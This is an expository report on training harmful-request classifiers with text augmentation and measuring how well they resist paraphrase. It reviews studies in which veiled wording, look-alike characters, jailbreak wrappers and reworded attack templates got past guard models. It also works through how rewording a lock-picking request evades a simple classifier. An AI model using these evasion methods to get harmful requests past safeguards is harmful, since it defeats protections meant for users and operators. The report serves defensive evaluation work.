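# Text augmentation and the robustness of harmful-request classifiers to paraphrase

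## Harmful-request classifiers, reworded requests and the case for augmentation

A harmful-request classifier is a model that scores how likely a user's message to an AI system is to seek dangerous or illegal help. Companies that run chatbots put such classifiers in front of the main model to block flagged requests, and some put another behind it to check the answers. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison of current products, calls these "input guards" and "output guards". The user controls all the text that the input guard checks, and can try to get past it by rewording the request.

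Developers have an easy countermeasure called augmentation. They can run their training examples through a program that swaps words, shuffles them or paraphrases whole sentences, and then train the classifier on both the originals and the altered copies. The reasoning behind augmentation rests on four separate premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

### From text to verdict

Text goes in, a number comes out, and a rule turns the number into an action. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the rule as

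$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{1}[s(x) > \tau]$$

where $s(x)$ is the score for request $x$ and $\tau$ is the threshold. The result is 1 (flag) if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 (let through) otherwise.

Very different kinds of model can produce the score. Logistic regression on words is about the simplest. It adds up a weight for each word in the message and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Guard models are among those that need the most computation. They are language models that a developer has fine-tuned to classify requests, responses or both as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early one, developed at Meta. The model takes a written list of forbidden categories together with the conversation and generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that first word serves as the score.

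Developers choose the threshold. A value of 0.5 is common, but *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for prompts in Bangla, uses 0.43 for its experiments and keeps a second profile at 0.35 for deployments meant to catch more. The filter can also send uncertain cases to review instead of refusing or allowing them. A flag need not lead to a refusal. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an Anthropic system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags, about a tenth of the total in one version, to a more accurate classifier that uses more. Because the second classifier checks these flags, the system can tolerate many false alarms from the first.

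### Two kinds of error and one fair comparison

A false negative is a harmful request that the classifier lets through. A false positive is a harmless request that it flags. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful requests it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags.

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 100 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags 90 of the harmful requests and 50 of the harmless ones, so its true-positive rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%. With a threshold of 0.8, it flags 70 and 10, so the rates are 70% and 1%. A true-positive rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. The usual solution is to fix the false-positive rate first and then measure the true-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this classifier has a true-positive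 rate of 70%.

This matters particularly for augmentation, because retraining on augmented data may only push every score upwards. Suppose the developer retrains, leaves the threshold at 0.8, and finds that the classifier now catches 80 of the 100 harmful requests but also flags 30 harmless ones, up from 10. To check whether the classifier has improved, the developer has to raise the threshold until it flags 10 harmless requests again, then count the harmful requests it catches. The count might still be 80, or it might be back at 70.

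Setting a classifier's threshold to give a certain false-positive rate fixes that rate only for a given set of harmless texts. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The classifiers in an earlier Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one exam-style benchmark and 26.05% of those in a harder one. A comparison between two classifiers is fair only if both are tested on the same harmless texts, and it is most informative if some of those texts are difficult.

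Researchers also use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5.

### Four requests about a lock

The request "How can I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" becomes harmless when one word, "neighbour's", is changed to "own". The request can also be reworded with its intent intact, as in "How do I open my neighbour's door without the key?" or, more distantly, "The couple next door are away this week. What would get me past their deadbolt?"

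A classifier has only the text of a request, and Schwarz labels requests by what they express, ignoring the writer's hidden intent and any permission that the text does not mention. By that standard, the three neighbour requests count as harmful, even though there are innocent reasons to ask about a neighbour's lock (the neighbour may be locked out, for example). They fit the "Criminal Planning" category in Llama Guard's list, which covers statements that could help people plan crimes such as theft.

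A crude classifier might start every message at a score of 0.05 and add 0.35 for "pick", 0.30 for "lock" and 0.10 for "neighbour's". These weights are invented, but training on burglary questions could easily produce similar ones.

| Request | Correct label | Score | Verdict at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can I pick the lock on my neighbour's door? | harmful | 0.80 | flag (right) |
| How can I pick the lock on my own door? | harmless | 0.70 | flag (false positive) |
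| How do I open my neighbour's door without the key? | harmful | 0.15 | pass (false negative) |
| The couple next door are away this week. What would get me past their deadbolt? | harmful | 0.05 | pass (false negative) |

Three of the four verdicts are wrong, and no other threshold would correct all three. The harmless twin scores far above both harmful paraphrases, so any threshold low enough to catch a paraphrase also blocks the person locked out of their own house. The last two rows illustrate paraphrased evasion, in which a user gets past a classifier by rewording a harmful request without changing its intent.

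A classifier trained on real data could often label requests correctly from their words alone. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested how well the words in a text predict its label in public safety datasets. On the 14 datasets where they could run the test, a classifier using only words and word pairs reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. They therefore built their own pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that share as many words as possible. In one pair, a question about home printers that produce passable "twenty pound" notes becomes harmless when "stage money" replaces "twenty pound".

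Schwarz tested a word-based classifier on such twins. He trained it on only 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from broad collections, a very small training set. It reached an AUROC of 0.976 on fresh requests of a similarly broad kind, but only 0.535, close to chance, on 70 matched pairs. At the threshold carried over from the broad data, it caught 72.9% of the harmful requests in the pairs and wrongly blocked 65.7% of their harmless twins. A word-based classifier can do this task, because when Schwarz trained the same kind of classifier on matched pairs, it reached 0.955 on pairs it had not seen. So a good part of the fault lay in the original training data, which had never made small differences in wording matter. This gives some encouragement for trying to fix classifiers by changing their data.

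Larger models have a milder form of the same problem. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, and found that Meta's Llama 2 chat model under its original system prompt refused 38% of them outright. They attributed this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. Llama 2 is a chat model, not a classifier, but guard models make similar mistakes. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) lists false alarms over innocent uses of "charge" and "punish". *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test in which IBM's Granite guard model flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts containing one suspicious trigger word and 10.62% of those containing three, while two other guard models flagged none.

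### Augmentation and invariance

*A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) defines augmentation as artificially enlarging a training set by means of transformations. The idea took hold in computer vision, where a slightly rotated photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. Few changes to a text preserve its meaning as reliably. Another survey, *Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing* (Li, Hou and Che, 2021), sorts the methods for text into paraphrasing, noising (small random disturbances) and sampling (generating new examples). Two popular, long-standing methods are "easy data augmentation" (EDA), which makes random word edits, and back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back.

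The altered copy normally inherits the label of the original. Bayer and colleagues call this label preservation when the label is still correct, and they call the probability that it is correct "safety", a term from earlier work on images. Their example of an unsafe edit is from opinion classification, where randomly inserting "not" can turn praise into criticism. Similarly, deleting the word "neighbour's" from the lock request leaves "How can I pick the lock on my door?", a harmless question that would enter the training set with the label "harmful". False labels of this kind are called label noise.

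Augmentation can also change the label on purpose. To make Llama Guard judge by the rules it was given, Inan and colleagues took unsafe training examples, removed the violated categories from the accompanying list of rules, and relabelled the examples as safe. Training on both these copies and ones that keep their label teaches a classifier when its answer should change and when it should stay the same.

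Staying the same is invariance: the classifier's output does not change under a given kind of change to the input. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give a usable definition for paraphrases. If $a_0$ is the original text, $\mathcal{A}$ a set of paraphrases with the same meaning, and $G$ the guard model, then the model is fully robust on that set when

$$\text{label}(G(a_i)) = \text{label}(G(a_0)) \quad \text{for every } a_i \in \mathcal{A}.$$

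The condition allows scores to vary between paraphrases, but every score must fall on the same side of the threshold.

Invariance alone does not make a classifier useful. A classifier that passes every message satisfies the formula perfectly but blocks no harmful requests. A classifier should also change its output when a small edit changes the correct label. If it gives the same verdict for the neighbour's door and the asker's own door, it is wrongly invariant.

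### Accuracy, stability and resistance to search

It is easy to read a good result on one measure as a good result on another, so the measures need keeping apart.

Accuracy on ordinary text is the share of requests a classifier labels correctly when those requests closely resemble its training data. The crude word-adding classifier could score almost perfectly on this measure if every harmful request in the test set contained "pick the lock" and every harmless one asked about recipes.

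A classifier is stable under natural rewording if its verdict stays the same when people phrase the same request differently without trying to evade detection. Pinneri and Louizos measure stability with the label flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one paraphrase receives the opposite verdict. They state that their method addresses natural variation and not attacks. They paraphrase the AI system's responses, not users' requests, so applying their findings to requests is an inference.

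A classifier resists search if it holds up when someone tries many rewordings and keeps the one that works. Suppose each paraphrase of a harmful request has a 5% chance of slipping through. Someone who tries one paraphrase will usually fail, but someone who tries 50 will get at least one through about 92% of the time if the attempts are independent. In practice they would not be quite independent, and an attacker who can see the scores would do better than random guessing. An average over random paraphrases does not capture this risk, because the attacker needs only one success. Schwarz, who altered the spacing and function words of his requests, says such fixed tests do not establish robustness to attackers who adapt. To test robustness to such attackers, Cunningham and colleagues had people attack their system for more than 1,700 hours.

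Bayer and colleagues list both small training sets and defence against adversarial examples as reasons to augment text. A method could improve a classifier trained on a small dataset without making it any harder to attack.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for augmentation is that training a classifier on altered copies of its data makes it harder to evade by rewording requests, without making it worse for users with harmless questions.

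1. The edit preserves the label. When a program alters "How can I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?", the result still asks for help with a break-in, and when it alters a harmless request the result is still harmless. One can check this by having people read a sample of the copies and count how many labels survive.

2. Training on the copies produces the invariance. The classifier comes to give an original and its altered versions the same verdict, and does so for requests outside its training set too. Memorising the particular copies it trained on would not be enough. The test is to apply the same kind of edit to new requests and count the changed verdicts.

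3. The invariance extends to the attacker's rewordings. The augmentation program may only ever have swapped "pick" for "open" or "lock" for "latch", yet the classifier also catches the question about the couple next door and their deadbolt, which no word swap would have produced. Testing this takes held-out transformations, meaning kinds of rewording that are absent from training, and it takes adversarial search, in which someone picks out of many rewordings the one that most lowers the score.

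4. No needed distinction is lost. While it learns to disregard differences of wording, the classifier goes on telling the neighbour's door from the asker's own. The evidence for this comes from harmless near-twins, and from the true-positive rate before and after augmentation at the same false-positive rate.

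## How often rewording changes a guard model's verdict

A researcher can measure fragility by rewording harmful requests and comparing how many a guard model misses before and after. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, did this with 13 guard models and two setups of Mistral, a general language model prompted to do the same job. They started from 100 plainly unsafe prompts and wrote a veiled version of each by hand, because they had found that automatic methods often changed the meaning. The veiled versions make the same requests through euphemism, metaphor or ambiguity.

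| Guard model | Missed, original wording | Missed, veiled wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 32% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 49% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 6% |

All 15 models missed more of the veiled prompts. The result for Llama Guard 3 8B matters most in practice because the model accounted for 56% of guard-model downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in February 2025. Each percentage point is only one prompt, however. Bassani and Sanchez expect worse results on requests that are less blatant to begin with. They report no results for veiled versions of harmless prompts, so it is unclear whether Granite Guardian recognized the euphemisms or just flagged odd phrasing.

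Milder rewording has smaller effects on average, but many individual results can still change. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five chat models 370 harmful requests, each in its original form and in four reworded forms, one of which was a back-translation. They measured whether the models gave usable harmful help, so their figures describe the chat models and not a classifier that screens requests. Back-translation barely changed the overall rate of unsafe help for some models. GPT-4o's rate was 5.4% on the originals and 7.0% on the back-translated versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 14.9% and 14.3%. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from 18.9% to 13.8%.

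Which requests failed varied with the wording. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the 370 requests got a safe answer in their original form and an unsafe one in at least one reworded form. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to at least one of the five forms for 27.8% of requests, nearly double its rate on the originals alone. Chance variation does not explain this, because no request changed from safe to unsafe when Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times. Rewording also led the models to refuse harmless requests they had not refused before. This happened in at least one form for between 6% and 18% of 250 safe prompts from XSTest.

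Pinneri and Louizos paraphrased AI responses and found that the verdict changed for 36% to 75% of the texts that Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma models had confidently rated unsafe. This is the nearest evidence for classifiers that read requests, because this report includes no study of the same design for them.

### New prompts, new topics and old benchmarks

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a larger drop. Young tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or research. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

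Part of the accuracy drop that Young reports across models comes from the different mix of prompts in the two sets. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a model that lets nearly everything through scores higher on the public set. Llama Guard 3 8B behaved this way in Young's test, passing 97.3% of the harmless prompts and catching 21.8% of the harmful ones. Its accuracy fell from 51.1% on the public set to 24.8% on the new one, but its detection rate may not have fallen at all. Young's totals imply that it caught 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones.

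After the same calculation, Qwen3Guard still shows most of its drop, from catching about 90% of harmful prompts to catching between 29% and 36%. Young names Granite Guardian 3.2 5B as the best at generalising because its accuracy fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it had little room to fall because it started barely above chance.

Even the Qwen3Guard result does not measure the effect of rewording, because the new prompts are not reworded versions of the old ones. They differ in topic, origin and how openly they state a harmful purpose. Some labels are also debatable. In one of Young's examples, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database, which is harmful only if the claim is false. Young suspects contamination (the models had seen the public prompts in training), but accepts that unfamiliar data or style could produce the same gap.

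Unfamiliar data can lower a classifier's score even without rewording. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on language models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. The data came from 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts. For one language model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996 on unseen prompts from the collections it had trained on, but 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole collection at a time and tested on that. The score probably fell because the classifier had partly learned to recognise collections. Six collections contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a prompt's source often reveals its label. A separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time.

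*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 moderation systems, gives a rough estimate of how much worse guard models do on new prompts. Its test of harmful requests includes 300 prompts written for the study and 420 from existing safety datasets, and excludes ambiguous cases. All 24 systems that took this test caught a smaller share of the new prompts than of the older ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 52.0% of the new prompts and 80.6% of the older ones, while Qwen3Guard-8B caught 91.0% and 97.9%.

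Qwen3Guard lost about 7 points on prompts that were new but plain, and more than 50 on Young's. Most of the larger drop seems better explained by the way Young's prompts conceal or omit their purpose than by contamination, which would be expected to cause a much larger loss on any new prompt. The comparison is loose because the topics differ and because Waibl and colleagues counted the model's "controversial" verdicts as harmful, which alone raises its detection rate from 82.3% to 94.9%.

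Rewording can also reveal that a model is familiar with its test. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model came first by a wide margin, with a detection rate of about 97%. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious because another Mistral model had generated 380 of the harmful prompts, so they had a model from a different family paraphrase those 380. The small model's overall rate fell to about 94%, and no other system's score changed materially. This is mild evidence that plain paraphrase has little effect on detection rates, on average, when the request stays explicit.

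### Flagging more can pass for robustness

Retraining that only raises every score also narrows the gap in catch rate between original requests and their rewordings. In an invented example, a guard model initially catches 90 of 100 harmful requests but only 60 of their rewordings, and retraining does not change the order of its scores.

| | Originals caught (of 100) | Rewordings caught (of 100) | Gap | Harmless requests flagged (of 1,000) |
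|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| After retraining, same threshold | 98 | 85 | 13 | 150 |
| After retraining, threshold raised to flag 20 harmless requests | 90 | 60 | 30 | 20 |

Retraining cut the gap by more than half, but the gap alone overstates the improvement, because a model that flagged every message would have no gap.

Besides veiling their prompts, Bassani and Sanchez disguised keywords in several ways, this time in the harmless prompts as well as the harmful ones. When they used look-alike characters, the four Granite Guardian models missed at most 1% of the harmful prompts, but they also flagged 92% to 99% of the harmless ones, compared with 1% to 3% in normal spelling. The models seem to have learned to treat the disguise itself as unsafe, so their low miss rate is weak evidence that they recognize harmful requests despite the disguise.

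Ranking classifiers only by the share of harmful requests they catch rewards the same behaviour. Waibl and colleagues tested 19 systems on requests inside jailbreak wrappers, which are surrounding text meant to defeat a model's safeguards. They labelled harmless requests as harmless even inside a wrapper. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught the largest share of harmful requests, 95.3%, but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2, which they prompted to act as a classifier, caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. For most purposes, GPT-5.2 is clearly the better classifier.

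This advantage disappears when false-positive rates are matched. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used rewritten harmful and harmless prompts to compare classifiers that read a chat model's activations with the model's own refusals. For each comparison, they set the classifier's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the chat model refused. At that threshold, classifiers that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the chat model refused 32%.

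The harmless texts used to set the false-positive rate need the same alterations as the harmful ones. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B would pass a check at 1% on ordinary harmless prompts but still flag 92% of disguised harmless prompts. Bassani and Sanchez acknowledge that few people have a reason to disguise an innocent question, but people phrase innocent questions in many ways, so this control is essential when testing paraphrases.

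*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a small guard model, includes such a control, but for disguised text rather than paraphrase. The same set of alterations raised the share of harmless texts flagged from 5.3% to 13.9% and the share of harmful texts missed from 4.1% to 12.3%. Changing the threshold could reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other.

### Checking the rewordings and the split

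Even with a matched false-positive rate, the rewordings must still ask for the same thing as the originals. If a paraphrase turns "my neighbour's door" into "my door", a classifier is right to change its verdict, but a careless test counts the change as a failure. Asking people whether the two sentences are similar can miss this problem. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that readers may call two sentences with different meanings similar when they differ by only a few words. It proposes asking directly whether the meaning is preserved, on a scale from 1 to 5.

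Rewordings that changed the verdict need checking most, to see whether they kept the original meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people edited texts to fool a classifier that labelled sentiment as positive or negative. The original sentiment survived in 90% of the edits that failed to change the verdict, but in only 58% of those that succeeded. An edit that changes the meaning is more likely to change the verdict, so checking a random sample of all rewordings would overstate how often the successful ones keep the meaning. The same selection effect should apply to harmful requests, although this study tested only sentiment.

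Zhou and colleagues used an AI judge to check whether rewording preserved the intent of harmful requests. The judge found that it did in 91.9% of back-translations and 82.4% of indirect rephrasings. Excluding the versions that failed this check lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined unsafe rate only from 27.8% to 25.9%, so changes in meaning explain little of their result. Because the same judge also decided which answers were unsafe, this check is weaker than independent human ratings would be.

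Paraphrasing can also make intent more obvious. One of the paraphrases in BELLS-O turned a question about hiding income through a shell company into one that mentions money laundering by name. Catching the second version is little evidence of how a classifier handles subtle wording. The more explicit wording also weakens the evidence that paraphrase left most systems' scores unchanged.

A sound test also needs rewordings that the model didn't train on, or it may measure only how well the model recognises familiar ones. Bassani and Sanchez found this problem when they tested a published attack that wraps a request in a fictional scene. The four Granite Guardian models missed no more than 2% of the harmful prompts, even when a prompt counted as missed if any of the attack's five versions got it through. Bassani and Sanchez then reworded the attack's template, keeping its logic, and the same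 models missed between 29% and 98%. They concluded that the models had probably seen the original template, or something like it, in training.

Finally, a developer should split the original requests into training and test sets before altering them, so that all versions of one request stay in the same set. Suppose the developer instead makes five altered copies of every request, shuffles everything together and sets aside a random fifth for testing. Each test text then has five other versions, each with an 80% chance of landing in the training set. The probability that none of them does is $0.2^5$, or about 3 in 10,000. Almost every test text is therefore a reworded version of something the classifier has already seen with its label, so memorising the requests would be enough to score well. Fomin's results suggest keeping whole collections apart too, since texts that merely share a source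 were enough to inflate the score.

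## How synonym swaps, random edits and back-translation work

Most comparisons of text augmentation methods include two older ones: easy data augmentation (EDA), which makes random word edits, and back-translation. Researchers mostly tested them on everyday tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and judged them by accuracy.

### Four random edits

Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, describe four edits. For each altered copy, the program picks one of the four at random and applies it to the original sentence. The number of edits depends on the sentence's length:

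$$n = \alpha l$$

where $l$ is the number of words and $\alpha$ is the share of them to change. Longer sentences get more edits because they can absorb more noise and still keep their label. Deletion works a little differently. The program removes each word with probability $p$, and Wei and Zou set $p = \alpha$.

The request "How can I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" has ten words, so $\alpha = 0.1$ gives one edit.

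| Edit | What the program does | A possible copy |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Replaces $n$ random words with synonyms | How can I pick the curl on my neighbour's door? |
| Random insertion | Puts a synonym of a random word in a random place, $n$ times | How can I pick threshold the lock on my neighbour's door? |
| Random swap | Exchanges two random words, $n$ times | How can I door the lock on my neighbour's pick? |
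| Random deletion | Removes each word with probability $p$ | How can I pick the lock on my door? |

The program looks up synonyms in WordNet, a free dictionary that groups English words by meaning, and skips very common words such as "the" and "on". It ignores which meaning the sentence uses, so it can replace "lock" with "curl", which WordNet lists as a synonym because of locks of hair. Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, added a check that a synonym is the same part of speech, so that the verb in "to back the government" never becomes "rear". The check would still allow "curl", because it is a noun like "lock".

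The copy in the last row is the mislabelled one from the first section. The program produces it by deleting only "neighbour's", which happens in about 4% of deletions ($0.1 \times 0.9^9$), or about 1% of all copies of this request.

Wei and Zou recommend making more copies when there is less data, because a classifier overfits a small training set more easily. For 500 training examples, they suggest 16 copies of each with $\alpha = 0.05$. For 5,000 or more, they suggest four copies of each with $\alpha = 0.1$, since further copies did not help.

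To check whether the edits preserve labels, they trained a network to tell statements about a product's advantages from statements about its drawbacks, made nine altered copies of each test sentence, and plotted the network's internal representations of all the sentences. The copies lay close to their originals, which they took as a sign that most labels were still correct. This is weak evidence, because a network that gives no weight to "neighbour's" would also place the question about the neighbour's door next to the one about the asker's own door.

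### What the edits did for accuracy

Wei and Zou tested EDA on five tasks. Two involved classifying opinions in reviews, and the other three involved telling subjective sentences from objective ones, telling advantages from drawbacks, and sorting questions by type. They used two kinds of small neural network that were standard before large pretrained models replaced them. The table gives the average accuracy over both networks and all five tasks.

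| Training examples | Without EDA | With EDA |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| 2,000 | 84.6% | 85.4% |
| 5,000 | 86.9% | 87.8% |
| All available | 87.8% | 88.6% |

EDA added three points with 500 examples and less than one point with larger sets. Increasing the real data from 500 to 2,000 examples without EDA helped more, adding 7.7 points.

Wei and Zou suggest that the gain arises because the noise makes it harder for the network to memorise its training set, and because the synonyms introduce words that the set lacks. Bayer and colleagues likewise count augmentation as regularisation, a term for methods that stop a model from fitting the quirks of its data.

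Each of the four edits helped when Wei and Zou used it alone, and changing about a tenth of the words worked best overall. Replacing too many words with synonyms or making too many swaps lowered accuracy. Deletion gave the largest gains at low rates but severely hurt accuracy at high rates. Insertion was the least sensitive to the rate, possibly because it keeps all the original words in order.

The EDA settings that help accuracy leave about nine words in ten unchanged, which limits how much EDA can change a sentence. The question in the first section about the couple next door and their deadbolt shares only "the" and "door" with the original request, so EDA would never produce anything like it at these settings.

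### From translation training to paraphrase

Back-translation began as a way to train translation systems. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) wanted to train an English-to-German system on German text that had no English version. They used a German-to-English system to translate 3.6 million German sentences "back" into English, then trained on the pairs, with the machine-made English as the input and the human-written German as the correct output. This raised the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by 2.8 to 3.4 points.

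The machine-made English did not have to be very good. When Sennrich and colleagues generated it with a cruder method, its quality fell by 2.7 BLEU points, but the system trained on it lost only about half a point.

For a classifier, the correct output is a label such as "harmful", and the input needs to be in the original language. The developer therefore translates a request into another language, called the pivot, translates the result back, and gives the new version the original's label. Wei and Zou note that researchers working on reading comprehension had made new training text by way of French by 2018.

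With German as the pivot, the lock request could become "Wie kann ich das Schloss an der Tür meines Nachbarn knacken?" and return as "How can I crack the lock on my neighbour's door?" The verb changes because "knacken" covers both picking and cracking a lock, and the second translator works only from the German. The sentence structure can change too, giving "How can I crack my neighbour's door lock?" Unlike random edits, a competent round-trip translation produces a grammatical sentence.

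### How much a round trip changes

A translation model builds a sentence word by word and gives every candidate for the next word a score. If it always takes the candidate with the highest score, the round trip tends to reproduce the original. Choosing at random in proportion to the scores gives more variety, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. If word $w$ has score $z_w$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

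$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Say "pick" scores 2, "crack" scores 1 and there are no other candidates. The model then chooses "crack" 27% of the time at $T = 1$, 12% at $T = 0.5$, and almost never as $T$ approaches 0.

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, tuned the temperature for text classification. A temperature of 0 gave copies identical to the originals, and a temperature of 1 gave varied but "barely readable" ones. Their classifiers did best with temperatures between 0.7 and 0.9. To get variety, Longpre and colleagues instead generated six English versions of each German translation and kept the one whose words differed most from the original.

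The pivot language and the translator matter at least as much. Mayaleh and Mayaleh (2026), in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning*, translated film reviews into French and back with MarianMT, a family of free translation models. Both examples they print came back word for word. The average similarity in meaning between originals and copies, measured by another model, was 0.9999 out of 1.

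In *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025) also used MarianMT, but on short Reddit comments and through ten languages, including Hindi, Finnish and Japanese. The average similarity was only 0.48. The two studies used different texts and similarity models, but these differences are probably too small to explain so large a gap.

Low similarity does not prove good paraphrasing, because mistranslation also lowers it. When Radliński and colleagues used the commercial translator DeepL through ten languages, the similarity was 0.87, but about half of the distinct words in each pair of sentences appeared in only one of the two, which looks like real rewording. With GPT-4-turbo, the similarity was 0.15 and the text more than doubled in length on average, so much of the output was probably not a translation of the comment.

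Translation models also do worse on unfamiliar material. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) reports that training with back-translation lowered a scientific-text classifier's F1 score by 7.5 points. F1 combines the share of relevant texts that a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The translation models had not been trained on scientific text. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026), which covers the West African languages Hausa and Fongbe, warns that poor translation can introduce errors into the augmented data. Requests full of chemical terms or criminal slang could well cause similar problems.

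### What a round trip simplifies

Radliński and colleagues point out that translation models tend to prefer common words, so subtle details can disappear. *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025), a comparison of augmentation methods, gives two examples. Back-translation changed "big" to "great" in the question "How big is our galaxy in diameter?", which does no harm. In a film review, it changed the praise "thrill ride" to "alarming ride", but the review kept its positive label.

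This preference for common words is a drawback when training a harmful-request classifier. Someone trying to evade the classifier looks for less plain wording and may write "jimmy the deadbolt". If that request were in the training data, its back-translated copy might well read "open the lock". The copies would therefore tend to be plainer than the originals.

Xie and colleagues found back-translation unsuitable for one of their tasks, sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, because it gives little control over which words are kept. They instead used a program that replaces uninformative words with other uninformative words and tends to leave the key ones alone. It rates a word as more informative the more often it occurs in the text and the rarer it is elsewhere. In the lock request, such a program would probably keep "pick", "lock" and "neighbour's". The label would then stay correct, but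 the classifier would never train on a version without the words that someone trying to evade it is most likely to drop.

### Back-translation without labels

The methods so far add copies of labelled texts. Xie and colleagues applied back-translation mainly to texts without labels, in a method called Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA). The classifier makes a prediction for an unlabelled text and another for its back-translation, and the training penalises any difference between the two. This is an early example of consistency training. For a labelled text $x_1$ with label $y$ and an unlabelled text $x_2$ with back-translation $\hat{x}_2$, the quantity to minimise is, on average,

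$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x_1) + \lambda \, \mathrm{CE}\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot \mid x_2),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{x}_2)\big)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the prediction for the back-translation moves away from the prediction for the original. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, and $\tilde\theta$ for a frozen copy of them. Because the copy is frozen, training moves only the prediction for the back-translation towards the prediction for the original. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in all the text experiments.

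Xie and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, on 20 labelled film reviews. It got 18.4% of the test reviews wrong without UDA and 5.5% wrong with it. Their best version, which started from a larger BERT that they had trained further on unlabelled reviews, got 4.2% wrong. The larger BERT got 4.5% wrong after ordinary training on 25,000 labelled reviews.

Much of this gain came from the unlabelled reviews, which the classifier without UDA did not have. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, applying the consistency penalty only to the labelled texts delivered between 20% (product reviews) and 48% (business reviews) of the full improvement. Good paraphrases do not seem to have been essential, since replacing random words worked at least as well as back-translation on all three collections of reviews.

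Xie and colleagues also offer a theory of why the method works. Imagine every possible text as a point, with a line between two points if augmentation can turn one text into the other. The points fall into connected groups. If augmentation never changes the correct label, one labelled text is enough to label its whole group. With $m$ labelled texts, the probability that a new text belongs to a group without any label is

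$$\sum_i P_i (1 - P_i)^m$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that a random text falls in group $i$. With 20 labelled texts and ten groups of equal size, this comes to 12%. With 100 groups it is 82%. Augmentation that makes more varied changes joins more texts together, so there are fewer groups and the classifier needs fewer labels.

The picture makes two of the four premises concrete for harmful requests. The label of the lock-picking question passes to the one about the couple next door only if a chain of back-translations leads from the first to the second. If a chain leads from a question about the neighbour's door to one about the asker's own door, harmless questions get labelled "harmful" too.

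### Why pretrained models gained less

Guard models are built on pretrained models, which have learned from a huge amount of unlabelled text before any task-specific training. Results for pretrained models therefore matter more here than results for the small networks in the EDA experiments. Wei and Zou expected EDA to bring little benefit to pretrained models.

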